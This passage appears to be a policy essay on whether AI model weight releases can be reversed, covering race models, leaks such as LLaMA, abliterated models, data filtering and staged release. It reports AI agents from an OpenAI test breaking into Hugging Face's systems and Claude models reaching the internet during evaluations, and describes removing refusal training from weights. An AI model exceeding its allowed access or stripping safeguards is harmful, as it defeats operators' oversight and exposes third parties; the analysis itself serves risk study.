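With several rivals, *q* can be high even if each is fairly cautious. If each of four rivals independently has a 20% chance of publishing during the year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%. Waiting is then worth about 20, slightly less than publishing now. So besides causing occasional mistaken releases, the unilateralist's curse gives careful developers a reason to publish without waiting, because they expect someone else to release by mistake.

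The value of waiting depends on when the rival publishes. If it publishes at the start of the year, the public gets the early benefits of 10 from the rival's model. Waiting is then worth 32 − 10*q*, which is at least 22, so the public loses nothing by the developer's restraint. The argument that "someone else will publish anyway" is therefore weaker than it looks if the rival will publish soon.

A company concerned with its own position would value waiting differently. Suppose the first developer to publish takes all the benefits while the harm falls on everyone. A developer that waits and is beaten by a rival gets no benefits and still suffers an expected harm of 20. Waiting is then worth 32 − 52*q* to the developer, where *q* is the chance that a rival publishes first, so it will publish now if it thinks *q* is above about 19%. Economists call publishing early to beat a rival "pre-emption",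 and it can destroy most of the value of waiting.

Competition can make firms wait as well as hurry. Fujii and Ishikawa (2011), in *Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry and Dixit-Pindyck option values under strategic interactions*, model two players who each decide when to take an irreversible step. If the one that moves second gets the larger share of the later gains, each may prefer to hold back, and better information can make both worse off. Suppose the early benefits are 10, the expected later benefits are 32, the expected later harm is 5, and a player that goes first keeps a quarter of what follows. By their formulas, if neither player expects to learn anything, one moves at once and the two together gain 37. If both expect to learn the truth by waiting, both wait and together gain only 32. This could happen in AI if a company that published a technique mainly helped its competitors. Joint decisions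 would then be as useful for getting companies to act as for getting them to wait.

### A catastrophe that everyone shares

It might seem that a sufficiently terrible outcome would make every competitor cautious. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Tan models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. One becomes the leader by deploying first, and the other becomes the follower. Their expected payoffs are

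Leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

where *V* is the value of AGI, *p* the probability that it is safe, *S* the follower's share of the value, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and *I* the leader's cost of deploying. The term (1 − *p*)*D* is the same in both lines because a catastrophe would hurt both players equally. It therefore cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds

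*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*),

and the size of the catastrophe has no effect on this threshold.

With *p* = 0.8, *D* = 100, *I* = 10 and a follower who gets nothing, each player prefers to lead once *V* is above 12.5. But the leader's expected payoff is positive only if *V* is above 37.5, and the two players' combined expected payoff is positive only if *V* is above 62.5, because the catastrophe would hurt both. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region", where each player deploys despite a negative expected payoff. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the upper limit would rise to 262.5 and the lower limit would stay at 12.5.

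Confidence in one's own safety work makes this worse. A player that believes its AGI has a 0.8 probability of being safe, and its rival's only 0.7, sees leading as a way to protect everyone. In this example, that belief reduces the threshold from 12.5 to zero, and a larger catastrophe gives the player even more reason to hurry. The player may be wrong about its rival, and the rival may also believe that its own AGI is the safer one.

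Tan's conclusion depends on comparing a player that deploys with one whose rival deploys instead, at the same moment and with the same risk. The possibility that both players wait and make AGI safer doesn't enter the comparison. The publication example shows how much this matters. In the version where the first developer to publish takes all the benefits, let the harm be *D* instead of 100. The advantage of waiting over publishing now is

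0.2*D*(1 − *q*) − 10 − 32*q*.

The harm stops affecting the decision only if *q* = 1, when the developer is certain that a rival will publish. Otherwise, a larger shared harm is a stronger reason to wait. With *D* at 1,000, the developer should wait unless it thinks the chance that a rival will publish is above about 82%.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, found in 2025 that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan similarly explains the difference between the two results by noting that the RAND players are still deciding whether to race, whereas Tan's are already racing and each assumes the other will accelerate. Which model fits depends largely on whether companies believe they could persuade their rivals to stop. The assumption that the winner takes nearly everything also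 suits AGI better than an ordinary open-weight release. If the follower kept a quarter of the value, the threshold for deploying would double to 25, and if the two shared it equally, neither would have any reason to rush.

### What a joint decision restores

If every developer able to publish a close substitute agrees to wait, *q* falls to zero and waiting is worth 32 again, 10 more than publishing now. The agreement doesn't have to include everyone. If three of the four rivals in the earlier example join, *q* is the remaining rival's 20% chance of publishing, and waiting is worth 28, still more than publishing now.

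The developers must also learn something while they wait. Suppose their tests detect a fraction *s* of harmful models and never reject a good one. Waiting is worth 12 + 20*s*(1 − *q*), which exceeds the value of publishing now only if

*s*(1 − *q*) > 0.5.

If tests detect fewer than half of harmful models, even a perfectly kept agreement to wait does more harm than good. Working together can improve testing as well as reduce *q*. If two developers' tests each detect 40% of harmful models and neither sees the other's results, both would do better to publish than to wait. If their tests fail independently, pooling the results raises detection to 64% and makes waiting worthwhile. Pooling helps less if the tests are similar.

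The developers can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop waiting. Suppose a model passes a year of tests that detect 60% of harmful models. The chance that it is harmful falls from 20% to about 9%, so the expected harm from publishing is about 9 units. If the loss from another year's delay would be 10 units, the developers should now allow publication, even if another year of testing would show for certain whether the model is harmful. An agreement to wait therefore needs a date or a test result at which it ends.

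Whether companies would keep such an agreement depends on how much of the harm they count. A developer that counts all 100 units has no reason to cheat if it trusts the others to wait, because waiting is worth 32 to it and publishing is worth 22. A developer that counts only 20 of the 100 units, perhaps because the rest would fall on people who can't sue it, values publishing now at 38, so it would break the agreement. In this example a developer has to count at least 50 units of harm before it prefers to wait, so an agreement among companies that count less than that needs penalties as well as trust.

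For this reason, Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work and proposes changing the players' incentives. One proposal is to require developers to deposit money before deployment, which they would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. Another is to share the winner's gains. In the numerical version of Tan's model, giving the follower 40% of the value would be enough to make the players wait as long as their joint interest requires.

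Tan also considers monitoring rivals. Reliable monitoring would let a leading company slow down safely if its rivals were far behind. But if monitoring revealed that a rival was about to deploy, a company might deploy first in self-defence. Monitoring alone would be least dependable close to release, when a joint decision matters most.

An agreement to wait, like a vote, is a poor rule for ordinary updates to a hosted model. If recalling an update means a loss of 5 units, the public would lose 9 units from a year's wait before each update, even if every company obeyed the rule and the tests were perfect.

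## Can a model be recalled after its weights are published?

After an open-weight release, people have copies of the model on their own machines, and the developer does not know who most of them are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) concludes that a "wholesale rollback" of all existing copies is impossible once the public can download the weights. The developer keeps some influence, but it shrinks as the copies spread.

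### From the first download to private use

Developers usually publish weights on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 there on 27 July 2026. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. Downloading them takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A developer that noticed a mistake within the first hour could delete the files and perhaps undo the release.

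The chance to recall a model soon disappears after its weights are published. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, was downloaded over 3 million times a month. One user may download a model many times, so there are fewer holders than downloads. But recall fails if even one holder keeps a copy and shares it. Suppose 10,000 people hold a model, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of deleting it on request. The chance that all of them delete it is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000.

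Some people who have the weights mirror them, meaning they post copies on other websites. The developer can ask those sites to remove the copies, but it has little legal ground if its licence lets anyone redistribute the model. Bengio and colleagues still regard removal by the large hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. Motivated misusers can find a copy elsewhere or may already have one.

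Suppose, as an invented example, that misuse of a published model causes 4 units of harm in the first month and 4% less in each month after that, for a total of 100. If the main hosts remove the model after two months and this prevents 60% of the remaining harm, the total falls to about 45. Complete recall at the same point would reduce it to about 8. If the takedown deters only casual users, who would have caused a tenth of the remaining harm, the total falls only to about 91.

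Other companies may also offer the model as a service. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven providers offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at Moonshot's price. Moonshot could therefore shut down its own service without ending access to the model. Its licence gives it more control, because companies that sell access to models and earn over $20 million in any twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before they use Kimi K3 commercially.

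Licences mainly restrain businesses that have something to lose in court. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, a use Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

Users often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely to save memory. Moonshot has already done this with Kimi K3. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, so the published files use about four and a half bits for each, where sixteen is common. A compressed copy is a different file, so a host that searches only for exact matches will miss it. Casper and colleagues describe ways to work out which models were derived from which, using only their weights. These methods could help a developer find copies and enforce its licence, but they do not delete the copies.

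Finally, people can run the model offline on their own machines, where the developer cannot see or block what they do. The developer can stop publishing fixes and guidance, but this mostly hurts the users who rely on them, and someone who wants to misuse the model may never have needed them.

### Modified copies

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can weaken that training. One recent technique, abliteration, alters the weights so that the model stops refusing. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* later reported more than 8,000. Many of these are probably versions of the same few models in different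 sizes and formats.

*Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) summarises a November 2026 report by the news outlet Transformer on how Hugging Face handles such models. In July the site hosted over 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code. In early October it removed a version of Chinese developer Z.AI's GLM-5.3 that its publisher had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Other models from the same publisher remained, including a version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

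The removal therefore took down one advertisement for misuse but left much the same capability available on the site. Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request it was tested on once its safety restrictions were removed.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals from models, said that most demand for the resulting models comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, agreed that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but he saw clear risks in giving them away and thought Hugging Face should discuss its hosting policy. The number of models on a site doesn't show who uses them or for what, so it can't settle this disagreement.

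A stricter policy would also be hard to enforce. Casper and colleagues note that hosts already struggle to identify models that break their rules. There are thousands of models with different designs, and testing what each could do after further modification takes a lot of computing power.

### What limits the irreversibility

Few people can run the largest models themselves. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. At an illustrative $3 per chip per hour, that would cost over $4,600 a day. Compressed versions need less, but Thunder Compute, which rents out such chips, says they still require several data-centre chips. A government or a rich criminal group could afford to run these models.

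Companies that host Kimi K3 lower this barrier by selling access for a few dollars per million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, so their customers need no chips. But these companies can monitor their customers and close accounts, which restores some of the control that Moonshot gave up. If they all agreed to stop offering a very large model, most people would lose access to it, although nobody could be sure of reaching everyone who has the weights. Smaller versions would weaken this control. Notebookcheck expects that distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of Kimi K3, will produce versions that run on a well-equipped home computer. These versions would probably have only part of the original's ability.

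Old models also become less important as people move to newer ones. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. An old model keeps its abilities, though. Its value to a hacker may fall as companies repair the flaws it can exploit, but a model that could guide someone through making a dangerous virus could still do so ten years later. How much a release adds to the danger when substitutes are available is a separate question.

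Without updates, a downloaded model becomes less useful for good and bad purposes alike as its knowledge goes out of date, but it also keeps its faults. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company hosting a closed model can give every user a fix at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can't guarantee that anyone will install it. Mindgard, a security company, needed a week to get around the restrictions of Kimi 2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, and reported the weakness to Moonshot. Even if Moonshot had fixed it promptly, the fix would have reached only the users who chose to install it, and people who wanted to exploit the weakness would have kept the old version.

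Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA. They warn that new threats may emerge before retrained weights are available, and they advise businesses to surround the model with controls they can update quickly, such as input and output filters. These controls protect a business from its own model's faults, but they don't stop someone else from deliberately running the model without filters.

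### Hardening a model before publication

A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights, but it can try to publish one that would be less dangerous if misused. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. A developer can instead keep that knowledge out by removing dangerous material from the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents about biological threats out of the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They then attacked the models with further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 weight updates. The filtered models were highly resistant to this attack. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

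Defences added after the main training have done much worse. One such method, "machine unlearning", is meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Casper and colleagues report that further training can typically undo these defences within dozens of steps, and that the most durable one lasted several hundred steps in tests by outsiders. Developers often claim resistance to thousands of training examples, so their own tests are a poor guide to what will happen after publication. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Bengio and colleagues put the advantage of filtering over these defences at about ten to one.

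Filtering still has serious limits, and Casper and colleagues are frank about them, although O'Brien is one of that paper's authors.

- Even thousands of steps of harmful training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It is unclear how far the difficulty of finding suitable training data would hold attackers back.
- A filtered model can still answer questions about biological threats if the user gives it a textbook or scientific paper that contains the answer.
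- The filter in *Deep Ignorance* also removed many harmless documents.
- Filtering works best for whole fields of science. It has done little to prevent toxic language, and it may be unsuitable for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

It is also uncertain how well data filtering works on larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models may learn dangerous skills from fewer documents, so they may need more thorough filtering. OpenAI's attempt to filter data for gpt-oss was ineffective, but developers publish so little about their filters that it is hard to tell why.

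OpenAI took another precaution with gpt-oss by trying to make the model as dangerous as possible before publishing its weights (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues, 2025). For biology, staff trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles. The resulting versions did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below the "High" danger level of its own safety framework. OpenAI took this as support for publishing.

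This test suits a permanent step because it measures what an attacker could achieve after the safeguards have failed. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. However, the result depends on the methods that OpenAI's staff knew in 2025. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a little extra training and longer reasoning took a model well beyond its advertised abilities. If there were a 10% chance each year that someone found a way to push gpt-oss over the threshold, the chance of it staying below for five years would be 0.9^5, or about 59%. Because the weights are public, OpenAI could not respond to such a discovery by restricting access to the model, as a company hosting its own model could.

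The test also clears only models that are too weak to be very dangerous. In 2025, developers of closed models were already reporting that their systems were approaching critical risk thresholds, and open-weight models lagged behind them by an estimated 6 to 12 months. A developer whose altered model exceeds the threshold would have to rely on filtering or keep the weights private.

### The dispute of July 2026

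Kimi K3 turned these technical questions into a political argument. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), its abilities came close to those of the best American models, which prompted an industry letter. American officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, and PPC Land later counted 77. Amodei published his reply on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights.

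The signatories and Amodei, in his post for Anthropic, both concede that a developer loses control of a model's weights once they are published. The two sides disagree about what follows from this.

The signatories also see permanence as a benefit to users, who can keep the knowledge and tools they build around a model. Suppose a clinic spends 10 units adapting a hosted model, which then saves it 3 units a year. If there is a 30% chance that the provider withdraws the model at the end of each year, the clinic can expect to save 3/0.3 = 10 units, so it only breaks even. If it holds the weights and uses the model for ten years, it saves 30 units, minus the cost of running it. Researchers can also study the same model for as long as they like. The signatories add that people can breach or misuse closed models as well, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

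The signatories and Amodei disagree mainly about when to act. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He argues that a model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while the defence would take years, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

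Amodei has the stronger case on this point, because harm from published weights appears only after it is too late to withhold them. Still, the two positions are closer than the public quarrel suggested. The signatories also support rigorous evaluation, and Amodei does not assume that open models would fail the tests. He mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that may make open-weight models safer. He also accepts that testing would be effective only if it were global and included China, which is a weakness in his proposal and most others.

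The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports the accusation that Anthropic plays up the dangers to protect its business from cheaper competitors. Amodei replies that he opposes banning American companies from using Chinese models because a ban would protect firms like his without stopping criminals. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds his complaint about distillation odd, since the AI industry has itself faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. It also argues that his concern about powerful AI in Chinese hands may be sound American policy but is not a safety argument.

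Both sides have commercial interests, which don't show which side is right. NVIDIA and Microsoft, which signed the letter, sell the chips and computing services that many people use to run open models. OpenAI also signed, but The Decoder says it reportedly continued to lobby against open weights.

An incident that same month gave the critics better evidence. During an internal OpenAI test, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). In The Batch, an AI newsletter, the researcher Andrew Ng called this a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier.

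He is right that a closed model can cause harm and that an open one can help to contain it. But the incident is a weaker argument for publishing every model, because a provider of closed models could give approved security teams a service with fewer restrictions, although it would have to arrange this before an emergency. The incident also isn't evidence about biology, where defenders can't repair the weakness overnight.

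### Tiered openness

Özcan and colleagues propose that a developer should open a model further only when there is credible evidence that it can manage the risks, rather than simply choose between "open" and "closed". They found no common standard for this decision, so one company may publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, which is how the unilateralist's curse would operate in practice.

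The stages could run from private testing to a chatbot, a programming interface, a service that lets customers train the model further on the developer's servers, and finally published weights. The training service is especially informative because it shows what people can do by altering the model while the developer can still shut it down. In the earlier example, a year of hosted access before publication was worth 16 + 19*s*, where *s* was the fraction of harmful models it revealed. This comes to 25.5 if ordinary hosted access reveals half of them, and about 31 if adding a training service raises the fraction to 80%, compared with 22 for publishing at once.

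A developer could also stop short of publishing all the weights by giving users most of a model and keeping the rest on its own servers. It could then disable the model by switching off its part. Casper and colleagues warn that this slows the model down, and that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, at least in small models. Encryption could in principle let people hold a model that they can run only with the developer's cooperation, but current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 is tens of thousands of times larger. A gated release is another intermediate stage, but it risks leaks.

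A tiered system should also distinguish between models. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. Size is only a rough guide to danger, but a single rule for all open-weight models would burden many that pose little risk. Amodei likewise describes open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good and welcomes proposals to exempt less capable ones from testing.

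The main objection to staged release is that a company could stop at a profitable middle stage and claim it was being cautious. Customers with sensitive data, or without a reliable internet connection, would then never get the weights they need. A published test that a model must pass to reach the next stage would make this harder. The test would have to be strictest at the final stage, because the developer cannot reverse it.

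## Can a model be recalled if only approved people receive its weights?

After a gated release, recall works only if every recipient keeps the weights private until then, and in the best-documented case they leaked after a week. Recall still looks easier than after an open-weight release, where most holders are strangers, because the developer knows who received the weights. It can vet the recipients, bind them by contract and tell them to delete the files if the model proves dangerous.

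### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, and Meta approved them case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. The weights leaked on 3 March, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026). Someone posted a torrent of them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrent users download files from one another's computers, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

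Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts online as shawwn, described what happened next in notes for an interview on 6 March. The torrent would have taken him more than 16 hours to download, but among the first files to arrive he found the download link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant, who had apparently included it by accident. The link worked for anyone, so he downloaded the model from Meta's servers and told others how to do the same. Meta disabled the link within two hours. Ninety minutes later, Presser had put a full copy on a hosting service that charged nothing for downloads. He assumed thousands of people got the model this way, but he had no count.

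From 6 March, Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, which removed copies that users had posted there. On 20 March, Meta (2023) complained to the code-sharing site GitHub about Presser's repository and the copies that others had made of it, and GitHub acted against all 403 repositories. However, Presser's repository held only a script for downloading the weights from another site, so removing it made the model harder to find but did not delete any copies of the model.

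The takedowns mainly affected people who were willing to obey them. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Stanford researchers who had built a model called Alpaca on LLaMA held back its weights while they discussed it with Meta. Meanwhile, one programmer ran the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on a laptop. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, said the model was now in "the worst place of all". Most of the public still couldn't easily get it, but any malicious person who looked for it could.

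Three months later, the model was still out of Meta's control. In a June letter to Meta, published by the US Senate (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley described its availability as "unrestrained". They argued that Meta should have expected this because the weights had so little protection. They also asked whether the company had considered letting researchers use the model through a programming interface or on machines that Meta controlled.

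On 18 July, Meta published the weights of the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The leak may have encouraged this, but it was probably not the only reason. According to the senators' letter, Meta's chief AI scientist had already called open models key to the company's commercial success.

The LLaMA leak is strong evidence that a developer can't recall leaked weights, but much weaker evidence that a leak does great harm. The senators mentioned automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and feared a wave of spam and fraud. Presser expected the benefits to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one. Neither the senators nor Presser had measurements, and LLaMA was far less capable than the models of 2026, so we could infer little about a leak today even from an accurate tally of its effects.

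### More recipients, more risk

Suppose that *n* recipients hold the weights, and that each independently has a probability *p* of leaking them, whether through malice, carelessness or a break-in. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The same formula is behind the unilateralist's curse, but here the least reliable recipient, rather than the most optimistic developer, determines whether the model becomes public.

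| Chance that each recipient leaks | 10 recipients | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking a model's weights, a leak is more likely than not once there are 1,000 recipients. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, because the number affects what the leak implies about each recipient's reliability. With 1,000 recipients, a chance of about 0.07% each would have been enough for a 50% chance of a leak. With 100, it would have taken about 0.7% each. The LLaMA leak therefore doesn't show that Meta's typical recipient was careless.

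The result also depends on whom the developer counts as a recipient. A developer that sends weights to 40 companies might count 40 recipients and, at 0.1% each, calculate a 4% risk. If 25 people at each company can copy the files, and the 0.1% applies to each person, the risk is 63%.

Some recipients are also more likely to leak the weights than others. One with a 5% chance of leaking adds as much risk as 51 with a 0.1% chance, so a developer gains more by excluding the worst applicant than by making the rest slightly safer. The risk also grows with time. If 0.1% is the chance per year, 100 recipients who keep the weights for ten years have a 63% chance of a leak, the same as 1,000 recipients over one year. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring recipients to delete the files when their project ends, although it would have to trust or check that they did.

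Recipients often do not fail independently, and this can lower the developer's risk. If 100 researchers worked in one secure facility with a 0.1% annual chance of a breach, the total annual risk would be about 0.1%, compared with about 10% if each kept a copy with that same chance of a breach. This is a good reason to bring researchers to the weights, as the senators suggested, instead of sending the weights to researchers.

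### What the known cases can tell us

Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta defended its gated release of LLaMA and said it had shared earlier language models in a similar way. It also calls LLaMA the first proprietary model from a major technology firm to leak to the public. If both statements are right, Meta's earlier gated releases didn't leak publicly, so gated releases don't always leak.

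Publicly known cases are a poor basis for estimating how often weights leak. Journalists report leaks but rarely write about weights that stayed where they should, which makes gated release look worse than it is. Undetected leaks bias the estimate in the other direction. The LLaMA leak became known because someone advertised it on a public message board. If a recipient had quietly sold a copy, or a spy had taken one from a university's server, the public might never have found out.

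Another early case, the leak of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion, is less informative about gated release because the company was about to release the model openly, so the leak mainly made it available sooner. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, the model reportedly leaked on 4chan in August 2022, before its release date, and users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it.

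The second case concerns NovelAI, a company that sells AI writing and image tools. An anonymous Hugging Face user, stopleakedmodel (2023), claimed in *2022年10月6日NovelAIのGitHubとセカンダリリポジトリ不正なアクセスで学習済みモデルが流出* that intruders took trained models from the company's code repositories in October 2022. This is weak evidence, and if the claim is true, the theft was from the developer itself, which could happen without any gated release.

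### The Mythos Preview incident

In April 2026, outsiders reportedly got into Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, without getting its weights. The model, announced on 7 April, is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic let selected companies use it to repair flaws before attackers found them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* puts the number of companies at 40. They were approved users of a hosted model, so this was not a gated release in the sense used here.

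Bloomberg reported about two weeks later that a small group from a private online forum had also been using Mythos. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group also guessed the model's online location, using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group gained access on the day of the announcement.

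The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. *Mythos Compromised?* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the group avoided using Mythos for cybersecurity work because this might have exposed them, and that they claimed to have gained access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems, and said it had no evidence of any effect beyond them. Techzine's *As Mythos fixes Mozilla flaws, unauthorized access spells disaster* noted that no one had yet independently verified Bloomberg's account. EM360Tech also distinguished the confirmed investigation from the alleged breach. None of these reports gives the investigation's outcome. Fortune wrote on 23 April that the group still had access, so it is unclear when Anthropic cut the group off.

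If Bloomberg's account is right, the Mythos group had unauthorised access for at least two weeks, whereas Meta disabled its leaked link within two hours. Anthropic was still in the better position, because the model ran on systems that it or its partners controlled. It could close accounts, move the model or switch it off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains how it switched off two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and announced the same day that it had to disable both for every customer.

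In the earlier invented example, where harm accrues at 2 units a month, two weeks of unauthorised use would cause about 1 unit, while a leak of the weights could cause all 100.

Ending access doesn't remove what people have already obtained. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws. Anyone who had obtained such a list before the repairs would have kept it after losing access. Techzine similarly warns that the results of Mythos scans could give an attacker a comprehensive picture of an organisation's weaknesses. Outsiders can also use a model's answers to train another model, which is called distillation. But in both cases, they get only what they extracted before the developer found them, whereas people with the weights can keep using the whole model.

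### Theft from storage

Weights can be stolen even from a developer that never shares them. Suppose the chance of this is 2%. If the developer also sends copies to 100 recipients who each have a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the total chance of escape rises to about 11%. Many recipients will probably have weaker security than the developer, especially university laboratories that have never had to guard against a foreign intelligence service.

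Recent security failures at Anthropic show that outsiders can get at a developer's work in several ways, even when the developer has strong reasons to guard it. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor whose summaries are AI-generated, describes two incidents, neither of which involved the weights. Anthropic published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error. It also accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

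Outside suppliers are a recurring weakness. The reported Mythos access went through a vendor's systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three other incidents partly to a failure of operational security. In those cases, a mistake in an outside evaluator's system let Claude models reach the internet during tests. These incidents suggest that a developer should count its suppliers, as well as its formal recipients, among those who could cause a leak. They don't show that thieves could have copied Anthropic's weights, which may have had stronger protection.

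Large weight files take longer to steal. If a developer limited the data leaving its storage servers to ten megabits per second, copying a model as large as Kimi K3 would take about two weeks, giving staff time to notice, though compressing the weights would shorten that time. A hosted service can operate under such a limit because its answers are mostly short pieces of text. A developer making a gated release cannot apply the limit to approved recipients, because they need the complete files.

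Theft is also harder to detect than a public leak, because a government that steals weights would want to keep the theft secret, whereas someone who posts them on a message board wants others to find them. A lack of reported thefts is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened. Fewer people would have a stolen copy than a published one, but it could not be recalled either.

### When gated release amounts to open release

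A developer can recall a model after a gated release only if no copy escapes first. Suppose every recipient deletes its copy when asked, and a release counts as reversible only if recall has at least an 80% chance of working. The developer can then accept a total leak risk of up to 20%. This allows about 220 recipients if each has a 0.1% risk of leaking the model, but only 22 if each has a 1% risk. The leak rate is hard to estimate because of the missing evidence described above.

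The earlier example of the value of waiting gives a second way to judge the size of a gated release. Publishing at once was worth 22 units, and a year of hosted access before the decision was worth 35. Suppose a year of gated release reveals as much as hosted access, does no harm within the approved group, and produces 6 units of early benefits instead of 4 because researchers can examine and alter the weights. If the weights leak during the year, the developer loses the chance to withhold a harmful model, which was worth 20 units. The gated release is then worth 38 − 20*L*, where *L* is the probability of a leak.

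With 100 recipients at 0.1% each, this comes to about 36, slightly better than hosted access. With 1,000 recipients it falls to about 25, not much better than publishing at once. Hosted access becomes better at about 160 recipients.

A release like LLaMA's, in which many people could apply for the weights and keep them on their own machines, works like an open-weight release with a short delay, so developers should decide on it as if they were publishing the model. A release to a few named organisations, with monitored storage and a deletion date, may remain reversible, but one failure of these controls would make it permanent. Letting researchers study the weights on machines the developer controls is close to hosted access, provided they can't copy the weights out.

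*Runaway LLaMA* instead concludes from the leak that openness does more good, because limits on access restrain conscientious researchers while bad actors use the leaked copy anyway. This is a fair criticism of limits that will probably fail. Developers who expect a leak should not give the weights to anyone unless the model is safe to publish. The argument doesn't apply to a small release that is unlikely to leak, or to a model so dangerous that even a brief leak would matter more than the lost research.

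A joint procedure that covered only releases described as "open" would also be easy to avoid. A company that wanted its model to spread could approve thousands of applicants, call the release research access, and blame a leak on one of them. The procedure should therefore be based on how many people can copy the weights and where the files are stored. It should count recipients across all batches, so that with a limit of 220, a developer adding 50 at a time would exceed it with the fifth batch.

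## Does holding back a model or technique help if others soon match it?

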